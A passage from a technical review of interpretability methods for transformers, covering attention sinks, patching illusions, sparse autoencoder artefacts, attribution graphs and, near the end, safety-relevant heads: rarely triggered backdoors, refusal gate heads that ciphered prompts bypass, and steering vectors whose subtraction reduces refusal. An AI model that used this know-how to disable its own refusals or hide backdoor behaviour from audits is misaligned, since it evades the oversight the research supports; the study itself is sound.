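- Consolidation heads, in the last two layers, attend mostly to the current token and BOS. They seem to finalise the answer.

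Ye and colleagues treat attention to BOS as an approximate no-op and note that it mostly occurs at positions that don't matter for the task. This is better justified than excluding BOS from the start, because they chose the heads by patching and looked at attention patterns only afterwards. But consolidation heads divide their attention between BOS and the current token, so their attention to BOS reduces how much of the current token's content they copy and may be part of the computation.

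The first search missed head 0 of layer 40 because its effect, 1.26%, was below the 2% threshold. At equals signs, this head attends to the current token when the sums are ordinary, but not when they are off by one. Ye and colleagues suggest that this change weakens the ordinary answer. If the head attends to BOS instead, it contributes to the task by becoming dormant. Adding this head and five others raised the share of the behaviour that the circuit reproduces from 78.4% to 89%. A researcher who excludes heads that attend mainly to BOS in the prompt of interest would miss this kind of contribution.

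Automatic searches often add up a connection's scores over all positions, which hides the problem. Haklay and colleagues identify two resulting errors. First, a connection that scores +5 at one position and −5 at another gets a total of zero. Second, a connection that scores 0.4 at each of 30 positions gets a total of 12, and outranks one that scores 10 at the single position where the answer forms. Idle heads could easily reach totals like this, because the little attention they give other tokens produces small outputs at many positions.

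Haklay and colleagues tested how combining scores across positions in different ways affects the ranking of connections in GPT-2 small on the "John and Mary" task. When they prevented scores of opposite sign from cancelling across positions, 17.1% of the top 1% of connections changed. When they ranked by the largest score at any position instead of the total of absolute scores, 17.5% changed. Repeating one method on different samples of the data changed less than 4%. On a task that involves comparing years, circuits that distinguish positions were about as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer connections.

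Their method can also detect the sink's role as a threshold. For a head at a given position, it separately scores the value, key and query connections to each position the head can attend to. If both prompts start with BOS, the value and key connections to BOS score zero. The query connection can still have a nonzero score, because it replaces the head's query only in the dot product with BOS's key, and the query may differ between the prompts. In the two-token example, lowering the sink's attention score from 5 to −3 has exactly the same effect as raising the content token's from 0 to 8.

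This works only if BOS counts as its own position. Haklay and colleagues handle prompts of different lengths by grouping tokens into spans with the same role, such as the subject of the sentence, and adding up the scores within each span. If BOS shares a span with the first words of the text, the total combines the sink's score with theirs.

### Patches that drive a dormant pathway

A patch can also go wrong in the opposite way, by making an inactive part of the model look important. This can happen when researchers patch a single direction in an activation rather than the whole activation, in order to find where the model represents a concept. If $v$ is a direction of length one, the patched activation is

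$$a_B + \big((a_A - a_B)\cdot v\big)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can change the output as intended even if the model doesn't use the direction for this purpose. The direction only has to combine two unrelated ingredients. One is disconnected, which means that it differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, which here means that it could affect the output but has the same value on both prompts. (A dormant direction doesn't have to belong to a dormant head or involve a sink.)

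Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that simply returns its input. For an input $x$, the hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. If a researcher runs the network on the input 1 and patches from a run on the input 5, the results are as follows:

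| Patched direction | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching the mixed direction works as well as patching the third unit, which actually carries the signal. The first unit differs between the runs, and the patch moves the state along the mixture, so this difference pushes the second unit to 2, a value it never takes in normal operation.

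Large models have plenty of room for such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden values, which an output matrix reduces to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden state are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in the layer 8 MLP that represents which of the two names comes first in the "John and Mary" task. Earlier work had found no significant role for this MLP. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching it produces the desired answer.

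Patching the learned direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured as a logit difference, by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP increased it by 8%. At the average logit difference of 3.5, the odds in favour of the correct name are about 33 to 1. Patching the direction would lower them to about 6 to 1, and patching the whole MLP would raise them to about 44 to 1. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. The disconnected part can't affect the output directly, so most of the original effect must have come from its effect on the rest of the direction.

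Makelov and colleagues argue that edits to a model's weights can work in the same way. A small edit to one MLP can change a fact in the model's output, even if that MLP doesn't store the fact, because the edit creates a signal along a dormant direction. This would explain why earlier researchers found that such edits succeed regardless of where the fact seems to be stored.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed the interpretation in a 2024 reply and argued that such effects can still be meaningful. The three-unit network offers some support for their view because, as Makelov and colleagues point out, rotating its hidden layer turns the supposedly illusory direction into the one that carries the signal. The distinction there thus depends on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues consider the real cases different because a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with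 the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz approached the dispute by asking how much of a learned direction's effect the network itself produces. They compare the direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place, which involves no training. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two states and $w$ is the gradient of the output, patching a direction $d$ of length one has approximately the effect

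$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)\,(d\cdot\Delta)$$

while patching the whole state has the effect $w\cdot\Delta$. The effects of perpendicular directions add up to that of the whole state. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining directions push the output back. The largest effect that any direction can have is

$$\tfrac12\big(w\cdot\Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big)$$

For $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and patching the best direction, halfway between the two vectors, has an effect of 1.207. For $w = (0, 1)$, patching the whole state has no effect, but patching the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This second case has the form of Makelov and colleagues' illusion. The angle between what differs and what affects the output grows from the first case to the second, with no sharp boundary between them.

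The same formulas apply to the attention score of a later head, with $w$ as the gradient of that score. If the head doesn't respond to the difference between the prompts, patching the whole state leaves its score unchanged, but patching along a learned direction can still raise it by up to half of $\|w\|\,\|\Delta\|$. If this is enough to compete with the sink's score, the patch activates a head that would have been inactive on both prompts.

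Tanyel and Ayvaz measured an effect of this kind in Qwen2.5-0.5B, using a film review that the model had to judge as positive or negative. They patched the model's state at the verb in layer 10 and expressed each effect as a share of the change from replacing the entire prompt. Patching the whole state had an effect of 0.09, while patching only the learned direction had an effect of 0.86. The learned direction's effect fell to 0.09 when they held all later attention weights at their original values, so almost all of the excess had come from heads whose attention weights changed.

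Across six small models, patching learned directions had significantly larger effects than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, the learned directions had an effect where the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04, and holding attention fixed removed 75% of their sum. The training objective accounts for most of the excess, because distributed alignment search usually rewards ever larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the directions to match the whole state's effect, their effects stayed close to that target.

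These results support Makelov and colleagues on the main point, because the network doesn't produce most of the excess effect on those prompts. But an effect larger than that of the whole state is not enough to identify an illusion. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole residual stream. They consider this direction faithful, and it passes the test that the MLP direction fails. It still has an effect of 127.5% when the part that later components can't read is removed. In the three-unit network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole hidden state, so comparing effect sizes would not reveal it.

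Researchers who report a learned direction should therefore also report the effect of patching the whole state, remove the direction's disconnected part, and repeat the patch with attention held fixed. If the effect disappears when attention is fixed, the direction works by changing where later heads attend. The model may normally use the direction this way, so the result counts against it only if patching the whole state doesn't change attention in the same way.

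## Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

Patching starts from a component or a concept that the researcher has already chosen. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite an activation $x$ as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, search for thousands of directions at once, without a list of concepts to look for. Researchers then work out what each feature represents from the texts on which it is active. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and give the usual form:

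$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ on this token. The function $\sigma$ sets most strengths to zero. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the $k$ largest. Training minimises the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, and some designs add a penalty for active features.

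The most common score is the fraction of variance unexplained, which divides the average squared error by the error from always predicting the average activation. Researchers also replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ in the model and measure how much the model's prediction error rises. To rank features by importance, they set one feature at a time to zero in $\hat{x}$ and measure how much more the prediction error rises.

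Squaring gives long vectors disproportionate weight. Suppose 99 tokens have activations of length 30 and a sink token has one of length 1,000. The sink contributes 1,000,000 to the total squared length, and the other tokens together contribute 89,100. An SAE that copied the sink's vector perfectly and output zeros for every other token would leave only about 8% of the total unexplained.

### One direction with nearly all the variance

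Massive activations create this situation in real models. Because they always occur in the same few dimensions, the long vectors also point in nearly the same direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured the effect in the middle layers of ten models. The first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most, accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance.

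If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction splits into two parts:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, $1-w_1$ is 0.00112 and the SAE misses 33% of the variance outside PC1. The total error is therefore 0.00112 × 0.33, or about 0.0004, and the SAE appears to explain 99.96% of the variance. The variance outside PC1 barely affects this score, even though it contains nearly everything that distinguishes one ordinary token from another.

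The importance ranking has a related problem. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and counted a feature as matched if the other SAE had one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Important features should be the easiest to find again. But in GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. The table also shows what happened when they removed PC1 before training:

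| Model | Variance along PC1 | All features: matched | Top 50: matched | Top 50: matched, PC1 removed | Error outside PC1, before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 14.1%, 13.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 92.0% | 22.7%, 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 94.5% | 25.5%, 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 99.5% | 33.0%, 21.8% |
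| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 93.5% | 20.8%, 20.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 21.7%, 21.5% |

The unstable features arise because an SAE can reconstruct the same long vector in infinitely many ways. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it. An SAE can reconstruct $1{,}000\,v$ with one feature along $v$, or with two features, $0.2v + 0.98u$ and $0.2v - 0.98u$, each with an activation of 2,500. The $u$ terms cancel, leaving $1{,}000\,v$. Since $u$ is arbitrary, each training run can end with a different pair.

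Such features look important because removing one upsets a cancellation inside the SAE, which has nothing to do with the language model. Zeroing one of the pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, an error of length 2,500, whereas zeroing both leaves an error of only 1,000. Delisle and Tan checked this in GPT-2 by removing only the sideways part of each top-50 feature, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. This did 97.5% as much damage as removing the whole feature, so the ranking had mostly picked out features of this kind.

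TopK training allows this because it limits how many features are active but not how strong they are. The pair in the example has a total strength of 5,000, while the single aligned feature has a strength of 1,000, so a penalty on total strength favours the aligned one. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs, the share of the top 50 features with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error barely changed. In older SAEs that rely on this penalty alone, 95–100% had a match in all eight models tested.

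Zero ablation is also part of the cause. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's strength with another of its own nonzero values, 83% of the top 50 in GPT-2 had a match, but the figure for Pythia-1.4B was still only 27.5%.

### Removing the direction before training

Delisle and Tan's main proposed remedy, which they call a bypass, is to subtract the PC1 part from every activation, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the PC1 part back to the SAE's output. It has to be added back because deleting it from Llama-3.1-8B raised the model's loss from 2.60 to 4.61. Replacing the PC1 part with its average at each token position left the loss at 2.60, so in this model it is close to a constant. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same replacement raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, probably because that model's massive activations do not stay at fixed positions.

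The bypass made the top features far more repeatable. In Qwen2.5-7B, inserting the SAE's output degraded the model 44% less than it did without the bypass. In the other eight models with this measurement, the reduction was between 0.6% and 11%. Part of the gain comes from freed capacity, since an SAE without the bypass used about 63 of its 64 active features to reconstruct PC1 on tokens with massive activations.

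With an existing SAE, a researcher can exclude PC1-aligned features from the ranking. Excluding features with a squared cosine of at least 0.01 to PC1 removed at most 4% of features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 had a match.

A feature can be repeatable without being useful. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by patching five of the top 50 features. The success rate rose from 0% to 7% in GPT-2 and to 38% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 2% in Qwen2.5-7B. Descriptions written by a language model predicted the top features' activity better in five models and worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Classifiers built on 20 features were about as accurate with the bypass as without it.

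The bypass helps little where PC1 is less dominant. The top features of both Gemma models were already repeatable without it. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 features had a match without the bypass and 92% had one with it. Across whole dictionaries, the share of features with a match stayed between 44% and 68% with or without the bypass, so massive activations explain the instability of the top features but not the general instability of SAEs. The bypass also leaves the sink signal unexplained, because it passes PC1 through as a single number.

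In vision transformers, registers can do more than the bypass to make an SAE's reported score accurate. In DINOv2-base, PC1 held 96% of the variance in the patch activations, and an SAE with a total error of 1.3% missed 34% of the variance outside PC1. The bypass reduced that 34% only to 33%. In the version trained with registers, PC1 held 4% of the variance, and the error was 43% in total and 44% outside PC1, so the reported score was accurate even though the SAE was no better.

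### Leaving out tokens

Lieberum and colleagues avoided part of the problem by excluding BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from both training and evaluation. This works if the massive activations occur only on those tokens. Delisle and Tan measured how much variance PC1 still held after they excluded the first position and all special tokens:

| Model | All tokens | After exclusion |
|---|---|---|
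| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, run without BOS | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Exclusion fails for Pythia and Qwen, whose massive activations also occur on ordinary tokens later in the text. It also fails for Llama without BOS, although it works best for Llama with BOS. Gemma Scope 2, Google's second release, also excludes special tokens, but its error outside PC1 is typically about twice its total error.

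One can instead exclude every token with an extremely long activation, wherever it occurs. Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Alibaba's models, was trained this way. On ordinary tokens, its total error and its error outside PC1 are almost the same. But if the 0.8% of extreme tokens are put back, the SAEs for an early layer do worse than always predicting the average activation. An SAE trained without these tokens has no features for them, so it can't help explain the sink, and inserting its output there can disrupt the heads that depend on the sink. In one test, GPT-2's loss was 5.32 with an SAE trained this way and 4.11 with an ordinary one.

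Rescaling helps only if it treats each token separately. Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations by one fixed number, which leaves their relative lengths unchanged. OpenAI gave every token's activation the same length before training its GPT-2 SAEs. The error outside PC1 is 1.03 times the total error on the rescaled activations and 10.9 times the total on the original scale.

### Scoring features by direction

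Long vectors also distort which features become active. An SAE normally scores a feature by the dot product of its encoder direction with the activation, so the score is proportional to the activation's length. *BatchTopK* training keeps a fixed number of the highest scores across all tokens in a batch. An activation of length 3,000 with a cosine of 0.02 to a feature scores 60, so it is selected ahead of an activation of length 30 with a cosine of 0.5, which scores 15.

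Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replaced the dot product with

$$s_i = e^{b}\,\|x\|^{a}\,\cos(x, w_i) + b_i$$

where training chooses the exponent $a$. A value of 1 corresponds to the usual score and 0 to pure cosine similarity. On Qwen3-8B, $a$ settled at about 0.26. With that exponent, and leaving out the constants, the two tokens in the example score 0.16 and 1.21, so the better match wins.

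Both kinds of SAE explained 77% of the variance, but classifiers that use a single feature were 81.3% accurate with the SAE that gives each feature its own exponent, compared with 66.7% with the ordinary SAE. Many of the additional useful features had no counterpart in the ordinary SAE, which had features that respond to length instead. Sentiment classification, however, got worse by 3.5 points, and a language model judged about 20% of the features in each SAE interpretable.

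On the quarter of tokens with the longest activations, the ordinary SAE's output was 9.5 times as long as its input, and its error was 185 times the variance. The 185 figure and the overall 77% can't come from the same kind of average, because errors that large on a quarter of the tokens would have pulled the overall score far below 77%. The 185 figure is therefore better evidence that the ordinary SAE fails on these tokens than of how badly it fails.

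Cosine scoring does not replace the bypass. It changes the encoder but not the squared-error loss, so a few long vectors can still dominate the reported variance. The bypass barely changed classification accuracy in Delisle and Tan's experiments. The two groups trained their SAEs differently and used different classification tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that differences in length among ordinary tokens affect classification more than the sink direction does. A researcher using either method should still report the error outside PC1.

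### Why frozen attention hides the sink

An attribution graph uses features to trace how a model reached one answer. Anthropic introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method replaces the model's MLPs with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP using sparse features. The active features are the graph's nodes, and each edge measures how strongly one feature contributes to another or to the output.

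To make these contributions add up, the method freezes all attention weights at their values from the original run. Suppose a feature with strength $z_s$ and direction $f_s$ contributes through head $h$ to a feature with strength $z_t$ and direction $f_t$ at a later position. In the version that Anthropic uses for SAE features, this contribution is

$$z_s\,z_t\,\big(f_t^{\top} W_O^{h} W_V^{h} f_s\big)\,\alpha^{h}_{ts}$$

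where $W_V^h$ is the head's value matrix. If the head is active and puts 95% of its attention on the source token, the contribution is 19 times as large as when the head rests on the sink and leaves the token 5%. The graph includes the resulting edge but not the change in queries and keys that drew attention away from the sink.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later ends in "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it attended to it. Kamath and colleagues say that this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts.

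Two other feature-based tools also fail to explain how attention patterns form. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers and developed multi-token transcoders, whose features move between positions using the model's existing attention patterns. They describe how those patterns form as their biggest remaining question.

### QK attributions

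Kamath and colleagues fill part of the gap by breaking up the attention score. Before softmax, the score is $x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual stream vectors at the query and key positions and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. An SAE rewrites each vector as a sum of features, a constant and an error. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term, which they call a QK attribution, for each pairing of a query-side component with a key-side component, and these terms add up exactly to the score. To find which heads matter, they also calculate each head's share of every edge, using SAEs at every layer so that an edge never passes through more than one attention layer.

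In the Aunt Sally example, the heads that copy the name respond to features for names and for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features of "Sally" in these heads' keys, the model stopped copying and predicted common names for aunts.

A second example shows how much a graph with frozen attention can miss. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on "banana" feed into the answer, and no clear difference between the graphs explains the opposite results. The answers differ because one group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another group does when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in these heads' queries shifted attention to "banana" from the first group to the second and changed the answer to "No".

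QK attributions explain individual scores, but attention depends on how a score compares with all the others. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They can calculate the terms for every position, but so far they must inspect them by hand to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere.

The sink makes this limit serious. Suppose a content word's score is 9 on two prompts, made up of the same terms each time, while the sink's score is 6 on the first prompt and 11 on the second. If we ignore all other tokens, the word gets 95% of the attention on the first prompt and 12% on the second. The word's QK attributions would be identical on both prompts, even though the head is active on the first and mostly idle on the second.

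A natural next step would be to explain the difference between the two scores, because it determines how attention divides between the word and the sink:

$$\log\frac{\alpha_{\text{word}}}{\alpha_{\text{sink}}} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\,(x_{\text{word}} - x_{\text{sink}})$$

The SAE's features at the sink are a poor basis for this, since they may be the unstable ones that rebuild PC1, or may not exist if training excluded BOS. But $x_{\text{sink}}$ is nearly constant across texts, so a researcher can keep it as one vector and split only the query and the word into features. Position encoding complicates the formula in most current models, as it does for QK attributions in general.

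*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis et al., 2026) also traces why heads attend to particular tokens, but without SAEs or patching. It looks for low-dimensional signals in the residual stream that cause a head to attend from one token to another, and extracts a circuit from a single run.

### Training a model to attend less

Instead of explaining a crowded attention pattern, one can retrain the model to have a simpler one. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate $A_{ij}$ to each connection between two positions. The gate is either 0 or 1, with a probability that depends on the query and key:

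$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad P(A_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-q_i\cdot k_j}}$$

Further training then closes as many gates as possible while keeping the prediction loss near a target. For GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, the target was 3.50, and only 0.22% of connections stayed open, which is fewer than ten per head on a 64-token text. For OLMo-7B, whose original loss was 2.25, the target was 2.29, and 0.44% of connections stayed open.

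Circuits in the retrained models are much smaller. Draye and colleagues needed 9 heads in the sparse GPT-2, and 61 in the original, to reproduce 90% of the behaviour on a copying task. They tried zero and mean ablation and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit for each model, so a poor choice of baseline is unlikely to explain the gap.

Attribution graphs became simpler too. Across ten graphs for GPT-2, 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads were needed to account for 90% of an average edge than in the original model. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours, because closed connections contribute exactly zero.

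Each head can also write nothing by closing all its gates, because the gates act after softmax and the model does not rescale the remaining weights. As expected, the sink mostly disappears. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token is concentrated in the first three layers and is close to zero from layer 5 onward, whereas in the original it stays high through the later layers.

However, the first token stays in the softmax even when the gate on its connection is closed. The token's score still counts in the denominator and can reduce the weight of an open connection to another word, much like the learned sink in OpenAI's bracket-counting circuit. A map of open connections would not show this. A researcher would have to inspect the softmax weights before the gates to find out whether the sink still works as a threshold.

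Some of the simplification from retraining may only make GPT-2's existing computation clearer, since idle heads in the original leave a little attention on many tokens and so add many weak contributions to each edge. But the sparse model also works differently. On two standard tasks, only 40–50% of its most important heads were the same as in the original. Its open connections matched the strongest connections of the corresponding original head in 5–10% of cases, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads.

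The low overlap between the two models' connections probably exaggerates the change. In the original model, the strongest connections in a head with a sink mostly lead to the first token, and the sparse model has removed nearly all of these in its later layers. Repeating the comparison without the first token would show how much of the original routing between words survived. Sinks are less likely to explain the difference in important heads, because Draye and colleagues chose those heads by patching rather than by attention.

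Draye and colleagues say they did not aim to preserve GPT-2's original circuits, so their sparse circuits are only hypotheses about the original model. A researcher can test them by patching the same heads and connections in that model. The sparse circuits are good explanations of the retrained model, and developers who deploy it can use them directly.

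## Safety-relevant components that are rarely active

Ablation results, patching scores and sparse circuits all describe a model only on the prompts a researcher ran. This matters most for safety, because the behaviour of interest may be rare. A model may refuse only certain kinds of request, or behave badly only when a prompt contains a secret phrase that someone planted in its training data. On all other prompts, the heads behind such behaviour can put most of their attention on the sink and look like heads that never do anything. The Llama 2-7B head that is idle on Wikipedia text and active on code is a harmless example.

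### Why averages hide rare activity

Suppose removing a head lowers the log-probability of the model's usual answer by 2 nats on one prompt in 1,000 and changes nothing on the others. A drop of 2 nats is enough to reduce a probability from 74% to 10%, but the average over all prompts is only 0.002 nats, which most researchers would treat as zero. A larger sample makes the estimate of this average more precise but doesn't increase it. A test on 1,000 random prompts also has a 37% chance of including none that activate the head, in which case the measured effect is exactly zero.

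If a head is active on a fraction $p$ of prompts, the chance of never seeing it active in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 prompts, the limit is about 0.1%. In a service that answers 10 million prompts a day, a head with that rate would be active 10,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million prompts.

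The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. If 3,000 prompts come from 30 templates, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent prompts, and the limit rises to about 10%. The limit also applies only to text from the same source as the prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{45}$ possible nine-token sequences, so ordinary text will practically never contain a particular nine-token trigger. A limit of 0.1% on ordinary text is therefore not evidence of what happens when an attacker types the trigger.

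Real refusals can be concentrated in the same way. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) gave Qwen3-8B 120 prompts on 15 politically sensitive topics. The model refused all eight prompts about Tiananmen but only one of the other 112, for an overall refusal rate of 7.5%. A head needed only for refusals about Tiananmen would seem unimportant if its effect were averaged over the other topics.

### Heads with more than one use

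A narrow test can also mislead researchers about when a head is active. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) used a tool built by Anthropic to examine heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of text, including heads that earlier researchers had explained using single tasks.

One of these heads helps the model keep track of line width by attending from each line break to the previous one. On broader text, the same head also connects the pieces of split words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the pieces of years, such as "1" and "776". When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, they found that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, even though the tokenizer splits years up to 1999 the same way. Neither the head's attention patterns on ordinary text nor its QK attributions had revealed this limit.

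Another head was known for selecting the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activate it most strongly is a multiple-choice question. It generally seems to find content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to mention, although Luger and colleagues are not sure that a single description covers everything it does. A researcher who looked only at the strongest examples would not have guessed that the head selects answers to multiple-choice questions. A safety-relevant use could be just as hard to spot if it makes up a tiny share of the data.

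For a third head, the researchers wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, with one city from elsewhere. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. This pattern was hard to recognise in ordinary text. In a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia into the residual stream. The attention weight was 0.87, and it fell to 0.08 when the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia". The token a head attends to may therefore be a poor clue to what activated it, and a search for trigger words alone can miss the cause.

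### Attention heads involved in refusal

Researchers can avoid the problem of rare activity by choosing prompts that should activate the heads they want to find. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, used pairs of requests that differ in a single word, such as "bomb" and "model". They scored each head by how much more attention the last token pays to the harmful word than to its harmless replacement:

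$$D_h = \text{average over pairs of }\big[\alpha_h(\text{harmful word}) - \alpha_h(\text{harmless word})\big]$$

A head that gives 5% of its attention to "model" and 60% to "bomb" has a score of 0.55. A head with a tiny value vector, or one that responds to any unusual noun, could also have this score, so the score only identifies candidates. Chu and colleagues then set the candidates' outputs to zero and found that later heads, which write the refusal, contributed less. As a control, they removed random heads.

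They also strengthened these heads and related MLP neurons by multiplying their outputs. Across six models, the average share of safe responses to adversarial prompts rose from 43.2% to 69.7%, while accuracy on four ordinary benchmarks fell by 1.7 points. This is good evidence that the components as a group influence refusal, but it does not show that each of them is necessary.

Frank's results show that a search that ranks heads by their direct contribution to the output can easily miss an important one. In Qwen3-8B, head 17 of layer 17 attends to the sensitive word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on matched control prompts. Frank calls it a gate because it seems to start a process that later heads amplify. By this measure, the head ranked 149th of 1,152 on 24 pairs of prompts and 292nd on 120 pairs. But removing it reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads tested.

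The later heads strengthen the refusal signal, but they attend mainly to formatting and position tokens, so they would be easy to mistake for idle heads. Excluding every head that attends to punctuation or other uninformative tokens would therefore remove part of the mechanism. The gate can also stay inactive on a request that should activate it. When Frank encoded the prompts with a simple cipher, the gate had much less influence.

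Frank found a similar gate head in Phi-4-mini. Removing that head alone hardly changed how often the model refused, but removing a group of heads across several layers had a large effect. People judged the responses without knowing which intervention had produced them. A head can therefore have little effect on its own and still belong to an important group, especially since other heads can compensate for its removal.

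Different search methods can disagree about which components matter. Li and Subramani found that, for the same task, circuits from integrated gradients and relevance propagation shared on average only 23% of the components that appeared in either. Circuits for two different tasks shared 56% when both came from integrated gradients. A head's absence from one list of refusal heads is therefore weak evidence that it plays no part in refusal.

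The effect of disabling a head also depends on the method. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of disabling single heads in two chat models. One scales down the head's value vectors, which is close to zero ablation, and the other scales down its queries, so that the head attends almost evenly to every token. Scaling down the queries weakened refusal more in both models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads mainly extract features from the prompt.

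Part of the difference may instead arise because making attention uniform activates an idle head. Suppose a head puts 95% of its attention on a sink with a value vector near zero. With 100 tokens in view, spreading its attention evenly raises the share of the other tokens from 5% to 99%, so the head may write a vector roughly 20 times as long. This adds a signal that would normally never occur at that position. Replacing the head's output with its default would separate the effect of this disturbance from the effect of losing useful information.

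### What steering reveals about refusal

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studies refusal using steering vectors, which are fixed vectors that researchers add to or subtract from the residual stream at every token. The simplest one for refusal is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it makes a model more likely to refuse, and subtracting it has the opposite effect.

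The study covered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. In each, about 10% of the connections after the steered layer reproduced 85% of the steering effect. Cheng and colleagues then repeated the steering while holding parts of the attention computation at their unsteered values:

| What they prevented | Average loss of steering performance |
|---|---|
| Changes in any attention weights | 8.83% |
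| Changes in any value vectors | 64.00% |
| The steering vector's direct effect on value vectors | 47.00% |
| The steering vector's direct effect on MLPs | 45.17% |

Steering therefore mostly changes what heads copy and has little effect on where they attend. The formula for a head's direct response suggests that dormant heads contribute little. If $s$ is the steering vector and $r_j$ the size of the residual stream at position $j$, by which the model divides during normalisation, the head's output at position $i$ changes by

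$$\Big(\sum_j \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{r_j}\Big)\,W_O W_V\,s$$

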